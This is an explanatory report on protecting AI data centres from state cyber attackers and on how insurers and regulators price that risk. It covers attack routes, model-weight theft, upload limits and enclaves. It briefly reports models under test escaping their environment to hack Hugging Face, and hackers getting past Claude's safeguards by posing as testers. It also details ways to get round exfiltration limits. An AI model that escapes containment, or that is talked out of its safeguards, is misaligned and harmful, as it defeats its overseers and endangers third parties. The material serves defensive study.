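# Security of AI data centres against state cyber attackers, and how insurers and regulators price the risk

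## AI data centres, state attackers and the ways a rare loss gets a price

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run artificial-intelligence models. Accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs, do most of the computing, and a large site connects tens or hundreds of thousands of them so that they work as one machine. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

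Few companies can afford the largest AI data centres, and foreign governments have reasons to take an interest in them. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich name China and Russia as examples of adversaries that may want to steal the technology or sabotage AI systems that armies and industries rely on. Security engineers try to stop such attackers, while insurers, lenders and regulators have to quantify the risk of a loss that may never happen but could be enormous.

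### The layers of a facility

The campus that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, shows how large AI data centres can be. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from satellite images, filings and company statements, puts the site at 824 megawatts of power for computing equipment and a capital cost of $31.2 billion as of November 2026. Its eight buildings draw about 103 megawatts each and together hold the equivalent of roughly a million Nvidia H100s, the chip that analysts use as a standard unit of computing capacity.

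*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released for comment in July, is the best public description of the computers inside an AI data centre. It divides them into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management.

The computing zone holds the accelerators and two kinds of fast network, one joining the chips within a rack and another joining the racks. During training the accelerators constantly exchange partial results, so most traffic never crosses the building's boundary, where companies usually inspect it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank review of existing security standards, found that the networks between accelerators lack the usual inspection points.

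Storage holds the training data, the weights and the checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model still in training. Operators need checkpoints because hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a run that has been going for weeks. With a recent checkpoint, the operator can resume from there instead of starting again. But a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, so each one gives a thief another copy to find.

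Users and outside data enter through the access zone, where a gateway passes each request to a server that can answer it. Operators enter through the management plane, the controllers and networks they use to start, update and monitor the machines. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, that can restart the machine, change how it boots and install low-level software independently of the main operating system. An intruder who controls it therefore operates below the level of most security software and can often spread from one server to many.

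Operational technology is the set of systems that control a data centre's power, cooling, doors and other physical equipment. Guo and Tomlinson leave it to a separate NIST effort, along with the building itself, the suppliers and the staff. This is a large omission for anyone worried about a shutdown, because accelerators stop without cooling however well their software is defended.

### Who owns what

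One company may own everything from the land to the model, but at Abilene the ownership is split among several. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure. Crusoe (2024) announced that it would design, build and operate the first two buildings, with money from funds that Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure manage. According to The Information, which the technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes, Oracle has taken a 15-year lease and rents the chips to OpenAI. The Information also reports $2.3 billion in loans from JPMorgan for the initial phase and a further $7 billion to finish construction.

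The landlord, the owner of the chips and the AI developer are three separate businesses here. Oracle is the hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run cloud computing at the largest scale. Elsewhere a smaller GPU cloud fills that role. CoreWeave, the best known, reported in its *2025 Annual Report* that it ran more than 850 megawatts across 43 data centres and that nine of the ten leading model providers relied on it. A GPU cloud may itself rent space from a landlord, which the trade calls colocation.

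Divided ownership splits responsibility for defence. The company that hires the guards may have no say over the management plane, and neither it nor the chip owner loses its own property if someone copies the weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators need protection from malicious code that a tenant might run. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), reads the NIST draft as sharing responsibility among all three but placing more of it on operators. Divided ownership also complicates insurance, since one attack can produce claims from the landlord, the cloud provider and the developer at once, a problem insurers call accumulation.

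### Secrecy, integrity and availability

An attacker can compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI data centre, and the resulting losses are very different.

Secrecy is lost through theft, above all of model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense but needs hardware to run the stolen copy and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the weights. The owner still has the original and may not notice the theft. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. The size of the weights helps the defender. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and exfiltration (moving the stolen data out of the facility) is harder to hide than the leak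 of an idea.

Loss of integrity means that something has changed without permission. An attacker might poison the training data, alter a checkpoint or corrupt the arithmetic, so that the model performs worse or misbehaves in circumstances the attacker chooses. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attacks on GPU memory substantially reduced a model's accuracy. They also describe silent data corruption, in which defective chips return wrong answers with no attacker involved. An operator who finds bad results could therefore attribute them to faulty chips, which probably makes sabotage harder to recognise.

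Loss of availability means that a service or the whole data centre shuts down. Attackers can cause this by flooding a service with requests that take a lot of computation, or by attacking the power and cooling. The owner knows at once and can calculate the daily cost. If Abilene's $31.2 billion were written off evenly over five years, which is a plausible assumption, each idle day would waste about $17 million, not counting lost revenue.

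An insurer can estimate the cost of downtime from the number of idle days. The cost of a stolen model depends on who has it, what they do with it and how soon a better model would have replaced it, so two honest experts' estimates could differ by a factor of ten. Of the three losses, theft may be the most serious for a government and the hardest for an insurer to value.

### RAND's scale of attackers

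RAND's 2024 work is also the source of the terms most people in this field use for attackers. Drawing on interviews with about thirty specialists, RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. It matched each class with a Security Level, SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to thwart it.

| Class | Comparable effort | Budget | Typical attackers | Matching level |
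| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
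| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 experts, years of work, skills years ahead of public knowledge | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

A state-level attacker is one in the top two classes, OC4 and OC5. The classes grade operations rather than countries, so the same government can mount both kinds. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only operations against the few targets they care about most. Whether a data centre faces an OC4 or OC5 attack therefore depends on how much a state wants what is inside.

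The top budget is about 3% of what Abilene cost to build, though it is far larger than a security department's. An attack may cost even less because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, and RAND warns against judging a system's safety by what it would cost to break in from scratch.

RAND's security levels do not guarantee protection. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart most" standard operations by leading states, while RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority ones. RAND also scored the feasibility of attacks for a single operation, but the risk grows with repeated attempts. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success and twenty independent attempts arrived in a year (both figures invented), the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

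RAND's 2024 scale covers the theft of model weights but not integrity or availability, so a high Security Level is no evidence that a data centre's chillers are safe. Its ratings for the higher levels are also informed judgements, not measurements. RAND's experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, but beyond that some thought SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could much hinder an OC5 operation.

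The scale is still in use. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprinted the 2024 definitions unchanged and extended them to research ideas. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, used the scale's top class of attacker as the adversary for a draft standard that also covers integrity and availability. In 2024 RAND said SL5 could not yet be achieved, but by August 2026 its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) described SL5 facilities that engineers could build with proven technology. These facilities would only run finished models, with limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed near the machines.

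### How a loss gets a price

An invented example illustrates the main insurance terms. A GPU cloud pays $2 million a year, called the premium, for a policy against cyberattacks. The policy's limit, the most the insurer will pay, is $100 million. If an attack costs the company $250 million, the insurer pays $100 million and the company bears the other $150 million. The insurer has bought its own cover, called reinsurance, for everything above the first $20 million, so a reinsurer supplies $80 million of the payment. A policy can also contain exclusions, which are clauses naming losses it does not cover. If this policy excludes attacks by states and a state was responsible, the insurer owes nothing and the company bears all $250 million.

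The rate on line is the premium divided by the limit, here 2%. At that rate the insurer breaks even, before expenses, if it pays out the full limit once in 50 years. If it believes such a loss comes once in 200 years, a 0.5% chance each year, the expected payout is $500,000 a year, and the remaining $1.5 million covers expenses, profit and the cost of holding capital to pay a large loss. This calculation depends on the 0.5% estimate, but no insurer can have a long record of claims from sites like Abilene, whose first building came into full operation only around September 2025.

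An insurance premium is the most visible of the four ways to price this risk. In its annual filing to US regulators, CoreWeave (2026) lists cyber insurance among its preparations, along with incident-response plans and regular penetration tests (attacks a company commissions on itself to find weaknesses).

The owner bears any loss that insurance doesn't cover, like the $150 million in the example. This risk is priced indirectly, through the cash the company holds back, the return that lenders and shareholders ask for, and the amount the company spends on security. That price is likely to be too low. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich argue that private firms will tend to underinvest in security because part of the harm from a breach falls on national security and on other companies.

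Governments can take on part of the risk through a backstop, a promise to pay some of the losses above what insurers can carry. The promise has a cost whether or not the government charges for it. If taxpayers cover $10 billion of losses from an event with a 0.5% chance each year, the promise costs them $50 million a year on average, even if that figure is not in any budget.

Regulation also puts a price on the risk, through the cost of compliance and the fines for violations. A company that considers only money will spend no more on a safeguard than the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught, so a $10 million fine and a 10% chance justify spending $1 million. Rules can also start outside the law. The NIST draft is voluntary, but Wiley Rein notes that earlier NIST publications became obligations in federal contracts. CoreWeave already sets requirements for the colocation companies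 that house its machines. Compliance can affect insurance premiums too. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich want a dedicated security standard for AI data centres partly because it would let a company show insurers, investors and customers how well it is protected.

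## How a state could attack a compute facility, and what is publicly known to have happened

RAND lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing a password to taking over the building by force. Its experts scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic defences. They judged eight methods probably infeasible for the bottom three classes, which include hobbyists and criminals, but feasible for states. A company that has never lost anything to criminals therefore has little evidence that it could withstand an intelligence service.

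RAND also found that attackers had already used the vast majority of the 38 methods. Few of the known cases involve AI data centres, though, so much of the threat model is inferred from attacks on other targets, and how much varies by attack route.

### The management plane

An intruder would probably enter the management plane by stealing an administrator's login or taking over a computer that administrators use. From there, they could reach the baseboard management controllers, and through them the servers and any model weights stored there.

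The controllers work below most security software, and an intruder's commands would look ordinary anyway, because restarting servers and updating firmware (the low-level software built into a device) are the controllers' normal functions. IAPS adds that stolen weights could leave through the management network instead of the main one. If the management network has its own link to the outside and nobody measures its traffic, a company that monitors its main internet connection could still miss terabytes going out.

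There is no widely known case of a state carrying out a cyber attack on an AI data centre. The concern comes from how the machines are built.

### Tampered hardware and firmware

An attacker can also alter equipment before the data centre receives it. IAPS worries about tampering with cables, cooling and power systems as well as computers. It considers parts made in China especially risky, though someone could tamper with a part made anywhere. A compromised network card could expose the data it handles, while a compromised power unit may only let the attacker cause a shutdown.

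Acceptance tests check that a part works, so a well-made tampered part passes them. The tampering is also done before the part is delivered, so there is no break-in to detect. It can be cheap, too. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

States use implants. RAND cites a 2013 *Washington Post* report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011 and planned to place millions of implants, some physical and some digital. It is unknown whether anyone has put one in an AI data centre. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible supply-chain attacks are, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none, because few people can take the equipment apart and look.

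### Insiders

Attacks by insiders are the best documented. Insiders already have a badge and a login, so defences built to keep strangers out do little against them. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job, and its experts broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk.

In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand pages from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages covered Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. Together they were close to a set of plans for an AI data centre, though they did not include model weights.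 Ding uploaded the files to a personal account on Google's own cloud service, which probably looked less suspicious than sending them to someone else. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, while he was still a Google employee.

Ding applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, and the jury heard evidence that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In its account, the Justice Department does not mention any official recruiting or directing him. If that account is complete, China stood to gain from the theft without running an agent.

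The OpenAI case of October 2026 is less settled. The Korea Times, in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), reported that OpenAI found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The company used its own models to examine the device and trace it to an engineer, whom the FBI arrested on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. The engineer is charged with intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty.

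Prosecutors have since described extensive contacts between the engineer and Saudi officials. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that, according to prosecutors, a member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit the engineer for an AI project in Saudi Arabia. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that, according to a later filing, the engineer's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also said the engineer had been in touch with the Saudi communications minister and had searched for internal details of OpenAI's meetings with Saudi bodies.

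The alleged link to a state consists of contacts, with no public evidence of instructions. The complaint does not allege spying, and the defence says the government has produced no evidence that the engineer worked for Saudi intelligence. When ordering the engineer's release in November, the judge said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now" (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). Prosecutors want that release revoked because they think the Saudi ties give the engineer a reason to flee (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*). *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) gives the trial date as 20 January 2027.

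A recorder in an office could help someone plan an attack on a data centre, even though it gives no direct access to the model weights, because executives' meetings may well cover new sites, suppliers and security problems.

### Signals that leak from hardware

A chip's power draw and the faint electromagnetic radiation it gives off both depend partly on what it is calculating. In a side-channel attack, someone measures either of these to infer a secret such as an encryption key. The attacker needs to get a sensor near the equipment or compromise a device that already takes these measurements, but may never need a login. The measuring itself leaves no entry in an access log and sends nothing suspicious across the network.

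IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, but it cannot be sure because chip designs are secret and hard for independent researchers to study. Reading terabytes of weights this way would probably take too long to be practical, so a more realistic target is the key to an encrypted copy.

RAND's experts disagreed especially strongly about side channels. Specialists who have worked for governments may know things that academics do not, or they may overrate exotic methods. An outsider can't tell from the published scores which is true.

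### Building controls and Volt Typhoon

The companies that maintain a data centre's cooling, power and door systems often want remote access to them. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and operators, warns about supplier connections that bypass a company's normal controls. An attacker who used such a connection could overheat the machines or cut their power, even without reaching the model weights.

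Ordinary defences can miss an attack on the cooling system because the security team usually watches servers, while the cooling may belong to a landlord and its contractors. Operators may also be unable to trust their instruments. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, showed operators normal readings while it damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

Attackers can cause damage by tampering with cooling controls. WilmerHale reports that in October 2026 attackers compromised refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until stores had to throw away stock. A data centre should be better protected, but its operators would have less time to respond because accelerators overheat much faster than food spoils.

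Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government attributes to China, is the best evidence that a state prepares for sabotage in advance. In a joint advisory in February 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI said the group had entered the networks of US communications, energy, transport and water organisations. In some cases it had kept its access for at least five years. The agencies concluded that its choice of targets did not fit ordinary spying and that it was preparing to reach operational technology and disrupt it in a crisis.

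The group was hard to find because it used stolen logins and the administrative tools already on its victims' machines, so there was little malicious software for a scanner to recognise. In November 2026, WilmerHale was still advising data centre operators to look for this kind of dormant access, especially in supplier connections and where office networks connect to building controls.

The agencies' list of sectors omitted AI data centres but included energy and water, which data centres depend on. A state could therefore stop a well-defended campus by attacking the utility that serves it. In wartime an attacker may use physical weapons instead of a cyber attack, as in the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026.

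### Stolen credentials at suppliers

Companies connect outside software to their own systems for purposes such as payroll, sales and messaging. An attacker who steals a supplier's credentials, or finds a flaw in its product, gets whatever access the customer granted. The customer's defences let the connection through because it is authorised. States have attacked through suppliers before. Russia spread the NotPetya malware in 2017 through updates to Ukrainian accounting software, and Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read US officials' email in 2023.

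The intrusion into Anthropic in October 2026 used this route. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral, a US startup that works on cyber operations for the American military and government, tested Anthropic's defences under the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed to get in. Its AI agents then got in through flaws in third-party business software in less than 12 hours.

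They reached salary information, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said they did not reach source code or weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules. Nobody has reported that a foreign state was involved.

Anthropic can take some comfort that the barrier between its business systems and its models held. But the attackers stopped and filed a report where a spy would have kept going. A spy could also use salary records and private messages to work out which employees might take a bribe.

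### What anyone has publicly confirmed stealing

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It listed other breaches, including one of Microsoft's email, and warned that data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Some model weights have leaked without a break-in or the resources of a state. RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Its examples are a Meta model that spread online in 2023 after the company shared it with researchers, and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in early 2024.

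In December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on RAND's scale, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Those ratings would leave both companies vulnerable to capable states. Ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, summarising the same report, notes that it contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models. Anthropic responded that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. The ratings are therefore informed outside estimates, which an inspection could raise or lower.

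The absence of a confirmed theft is not very reassuring. According to IAPS, after a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government and chose not to notify the authorities. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. Even a victim that knows of a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet.

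The absence of known sabotage is somewhat better evidence that none has happened. Customers and lenders would notice if a large data centre stopped working for weeks, although the operator might blame faulty equipment, rightly or wrongly. State hackers who gain access for later use, as Volt Typhoon did, would cause no outage until they decided to act.

### What AI does to the attacker's costs

RAND classifies attackers on the assumption that skilled people are expensive. An operation in the second-highest class takes 100 specialists working for a year. AI agents now do some of the work of such specialists.

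The first well-described state campaign of this kind took place in September 2025. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports the account Anthropic published that November. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by telling it they were security testers working for the targets. Claude then did 80% to 90% of the work against roughly 30 organisations, while people stepped in at a few decision points. As many as four intrusions succeeded, and some of them yielded sensitive information.

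Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with "high confidence", based on the hackers' infrastructure and other clues. Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* noted at the time that independent agencies had not confirmed this, and a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the attribution "unfounded speculation". The evidence for the degree of automation is stronger than the evidence for the attribution, since Anthropic could see what its own model was doing.

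If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team can run five to ten times as many operations. If attempts were independent and each had a 2% chance of success, going from 20 a year to 100 would raise the chance of at least one success in a year from 33% to 87%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that stops one AI agent will often stop the next, so the true increase is probably smaller, though it could still be large.

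By late 2026 this kind of automation was no longer unusual. In an alert of 13 November, described in Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*, the FBI said that Artex, a freely available AI-powered hacking framework, had helped some intruders gain privileged access in under three hours. The *New York Times* reported in December that US officials suspected China-linked hackers of using Artex against systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. China denies involvement. The FBI's alert did not connect Artex to those breaches or name China, and investigators had not established whether the intruders obtained anything particularly sensitive, according to Gulf News.

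Fast attacks can also happen without a hostile government behind them. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face within hours, a job that would take a talented hacker a couple of weeks, according to people who spoke to Business Standard for *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

Those models were running without their usual safeguards. A state would have to trick a commercial model, as the 2025 hackers did, or use one that has no safeguards. Stolen weights would give it such a model, so one successful theft could make later attacks easier.

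AI helps much less with tampering with a power unit or bribing a technician, which still require people and time and carry some risk of arrest. Attacks through software and logins are becoming easier. These include attacks that use suppliers' credentials and, where a data centre's networks are poorly separated, attacks on the management plane and building controls.

### The claim that every data centre is vulnerable

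The most sweeping public claim comes from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. Its founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, argued in 2025 that every American AI data centre was open to Chinese espionage, including those still under construction. Perrigo described their evidence in the *TIME* article *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, after seeing a redacted version of their report.

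During a year of research, the Harrises interviewed officials, operators and former staff of AI developers. They and former US special forces specialists in cyberespionage also visited a data centre of a leading technology company. The Harrises heard of one attack on an AI data centre in which someone stole intellectual property, and another that would have shut a facility for months if it had succeeded. A former OpenAI researcher told them of two weaknesses that could allow a state to steal weights. One had gone unfixed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

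This is enough to show that some sites had serious weaknesses, but not that every site did. The evidence comes from one visit and a set of interviews, and people who agree to talk about bad security may have seen more of it than most. The Harrises name neither the victims nor the attackers in the two incidents, so outsiders can't check whether a state was responsible or whether the stolen property included model weights. Weak security also doesn't prove that anything was stolen, because a site can be vulnerable to China for years without China choosing to attack it.

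The broad conclusion still looks right without the anecdotes. RAND reached a similar view of the top class of attacker by a different method, and the ratings reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 also support it, though these sources share some experts and assumptions and so are not fully independent. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, made the simplest argument to Perrigo, which is that criminal gangs have already hacked their way to Nvidia's intellectual property and China's intelligence services are far more capable.

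The Harrises' claim about sabotage would matter most to an insurer. They say an attack costing as little as $20,000 could shut a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. If the facility is written off evenly over five years, the shutdown would waste $200 million to $400 million, or 10,000 to 20,000 times the cost of the attack. Much of the delay would come from replacing parts. Many critical components come mostly or only from China, some are on back orders of several years, and the Harrises expect China to hold back shipments if it wants a site to stay shut. Outsiders can verify the long waits for parts, but outside engineers cannot test the $20,000 figure because the version Perrigo saw left out the details of that attack.

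## Protecting model weights and training runs inside the cluster

The most detailed public plan for keeping a state's best hackers away from model weights is the draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from the leading AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. The task force does not expect developers to adopt SL5 now, but by 2028 or 2029 it wants them to be able to switch within six months of deciding to.

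The draft therefore concentrates on requirements that take years to meet, such as purpose-built rooms and chips with new security features, and leaves most everyday security to existing rules. It is intended mainly for a company whose models are close to doing AI research on their own. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from that research than from selling access to its models. The network they describe has no connection to the outside world, so it could not serve the public.

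### The SL5 network and its weight enclaves

The outer layer is an air gap. A company does its most sensitive training and research on the SL5 network, where nothing connects to the internet. The network can span several sites, even an office in San Francisco, as long as each site meets the same physical standard and joins over an encrypted link.

Weight enclaves are isolated sections of the network, and they are the only places where anyone may use protected weights. They contain only machines that must read the weights directly to train a model, fine-tune it, run it or study how it works internally. Other machines stay outside, including those that run less sensitive models. An intruder who takes over a researcher's computer is therefore on the SL5 network but still has to get into an enclave to use the weights.

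An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed. To sign a program, the company uses a secret key to compute a signature, a short code that others can check but cannot forge. The accelerators check the signature before running anything, so an altered program will not start. Thiergart and colleagues also ban interactive coding in enclaves, where a researcher types a command and sees the result at once, because nobody would have tested the command. Experiments that AI models design and run take place in confined machines outside the enclaves. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights.

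The next control is a limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second. Hardware enforces it, so even an intruder who controls all the software inside cannot raise it.

Data travelling between sites passes through two encryptors in a row, from different manufacturers. If one has a bug or a hidden backdoor, the other still protects the traffic. Both must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Companies that can get government help may be better off with encryptors that the NSA has certified to a higher standard.

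Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly to each other over a network. Anything too big for the bandwidth limit, such as a full set of weights, has to travel between them on encrypted, physically protected disks.

### The bandwidth calculation

The limit on outgoing data should keep working after the other controls have failed. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* set out the idea in 2024. Because weights are so large, an operator may be able to choose an upload limit that is high enough for the text customers need but too low for attackers to extract the model, even if they completely control the servers. At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted upload limits, according to Roy Rinberg, who has written several papers on weight theft and has a co-author who works there.

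The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the rate at which data can leave the cluster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Copying it out would take about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second, or about 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes per second.

| What the thief wants | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second | At 10 kB per second |
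| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large model | 2 TB | 23 days | 7.6 months | 6.3 years |
| The same model, compressed to a quarter | 500 GB | 5.8 days | 58 days | 1.6 years |
| Small model | 20 GB | 5.6 hours | 2.3 days | 23 days |
| A short piece of code | 10 kB | 0.01 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 second |

Thiergart and colleagues do not specify an exact rate. One sensible rule would be to set it low enough that stealing the model takes longer than the model stays valuable. If the model stays valuable for a year, the limit for a 2-terabyte model is about 63 kilobytes per second. Text takes up roughly four bytes per token (a word or part of a word), so about 300 people could receive answers at once at 50 tokens a second each, which is enough for a research team but not for a public chatbot.

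An operator can get more use out of the enclave's outbound data allowance by sending less data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or releasing only a high-level plan for an experiment and having a weaker model outside the enclave carry it out.

Commercial services can't set the limit as low, because it must cover the data that customers need to receive. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, give the example of a single wire that carries at most 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who used the whole allowance could take a 2-terabyte model in 20 days. Ordinary text compresses much more than weights do, so an operator that compresses its answers can lower the limit without cutting anyone off. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) takes this further with a design in which the most capable model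 only answers a weaker model's questions, a few bits at a time, and the weaker model writes the text that the user sees.

A limit protects only the routes it covers, so if the management network has its own link to the outside, that link needs a limit too. The calculation assumes that the building is secure, because a memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold 2 terabytes and someone could carry the data out by hand.

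### Ways around the limit

Thieves can compress model weights to reduce the amount of data they need to move out of the data centre. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks the model to a quarter of its size, usually with some loss of quality. Thieves can also use methods that take too long to unpack to be useful to a company serving customers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines several defences, including training models that are harder to compress and adding watermarks to help identify stolen copies. It also proposes limiting transfers between machines inside the data centre, so that the servers holding the weights are separate from those that need a fast connection to send images or audio to users.

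Smaller models are harder to protect by limiting how fast data can leave the cluster. Thiergart and colleagues say their limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and that an operator needs other controls if it isn't. An attacker could copy out a 20-gigabyte model in a few hours at a rate that would make a large one take weeks.

Thieves can also hide weights in the data centre's normal answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, so an attacker who controls the server could encode the weights in those picks while the text still reads normally. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a check in which a second, trusted machine repeats the calculation, using random numbers known in advance, to test whether the server picked the correct token. Small differences in how chips do arithmetic mean that even an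 uncompromised server sometimes deviates, so a thief can still hide a little data in the deviations.

A forum discussion, *how would you steal model weights out of a datacenter*, estimates that this kind of check cuts the most that can leak to about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum. One participant also calculated that stealing a 1-terabyte model would cost $1.4 million at $25 per million tokens, but that is too low by a factor of eight because it treats a terabyte as 1 trillion bits instead of 8 trillion. With the correct conversion, stealing a 2-terabyte model without the check would take about 900 billion tokens and cost about $23 million, well within the $1 billion budget of RAND's top class of attacker. With the check, it would cost about $4.5 billion, or about $1.1 billion if the thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size. The check therefore makes this route very expensive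 but doesn't quite rule it out for a top-priority operation.

A thief could also leak less data in each answer and continue for months. This is hard to monitor because ordinary statistical tests give more false alarms the more often someone checks the results. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies methods that keep the false alarm rate within a set limit no matter when or how often the operator checks.

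A rival can also openly copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. This requires only an account, and a bandwidth limit doesn't prevent it because the answers are what the customer paid for. The SL5 network avoids the problem by having no outside customers.

The bandwidth limit is least useful against the theft of algorithms, because they are small. Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security* that algorithmic secrets can be "just a couple lines of code". They are also valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. They list 44 ways to steal such ideas, and the experts they consulted rated human routes, such as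 careless conversations, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Their main answer is compartmentalisation, dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. This probably hinders a research company more than a bandwidth limit does, because researchers work by talking to each other.

### Confidential computing on accelerators

In an ordinary server, the host processor, the general-purpose chip that manages the machine, loads the model onto the accelerators, so anyone who controls the host, including an administrator, can usually read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights arrive encrypted, the accelerator decrypts them in memory that the host cannot read, and it encrypts any results before they leave.

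The owner of the weights also needs to know that the machine at the other end really works this way. Attestation provides the evidence:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each accelerator.
2. When the accelerator starts, it records a fingerprint of the firmware it loads.
3. It signs the fingerprint with its key and sends it to the owner of the weights.
4. The owner compares it with a list of approved firmware and hands over the weights only if they match.

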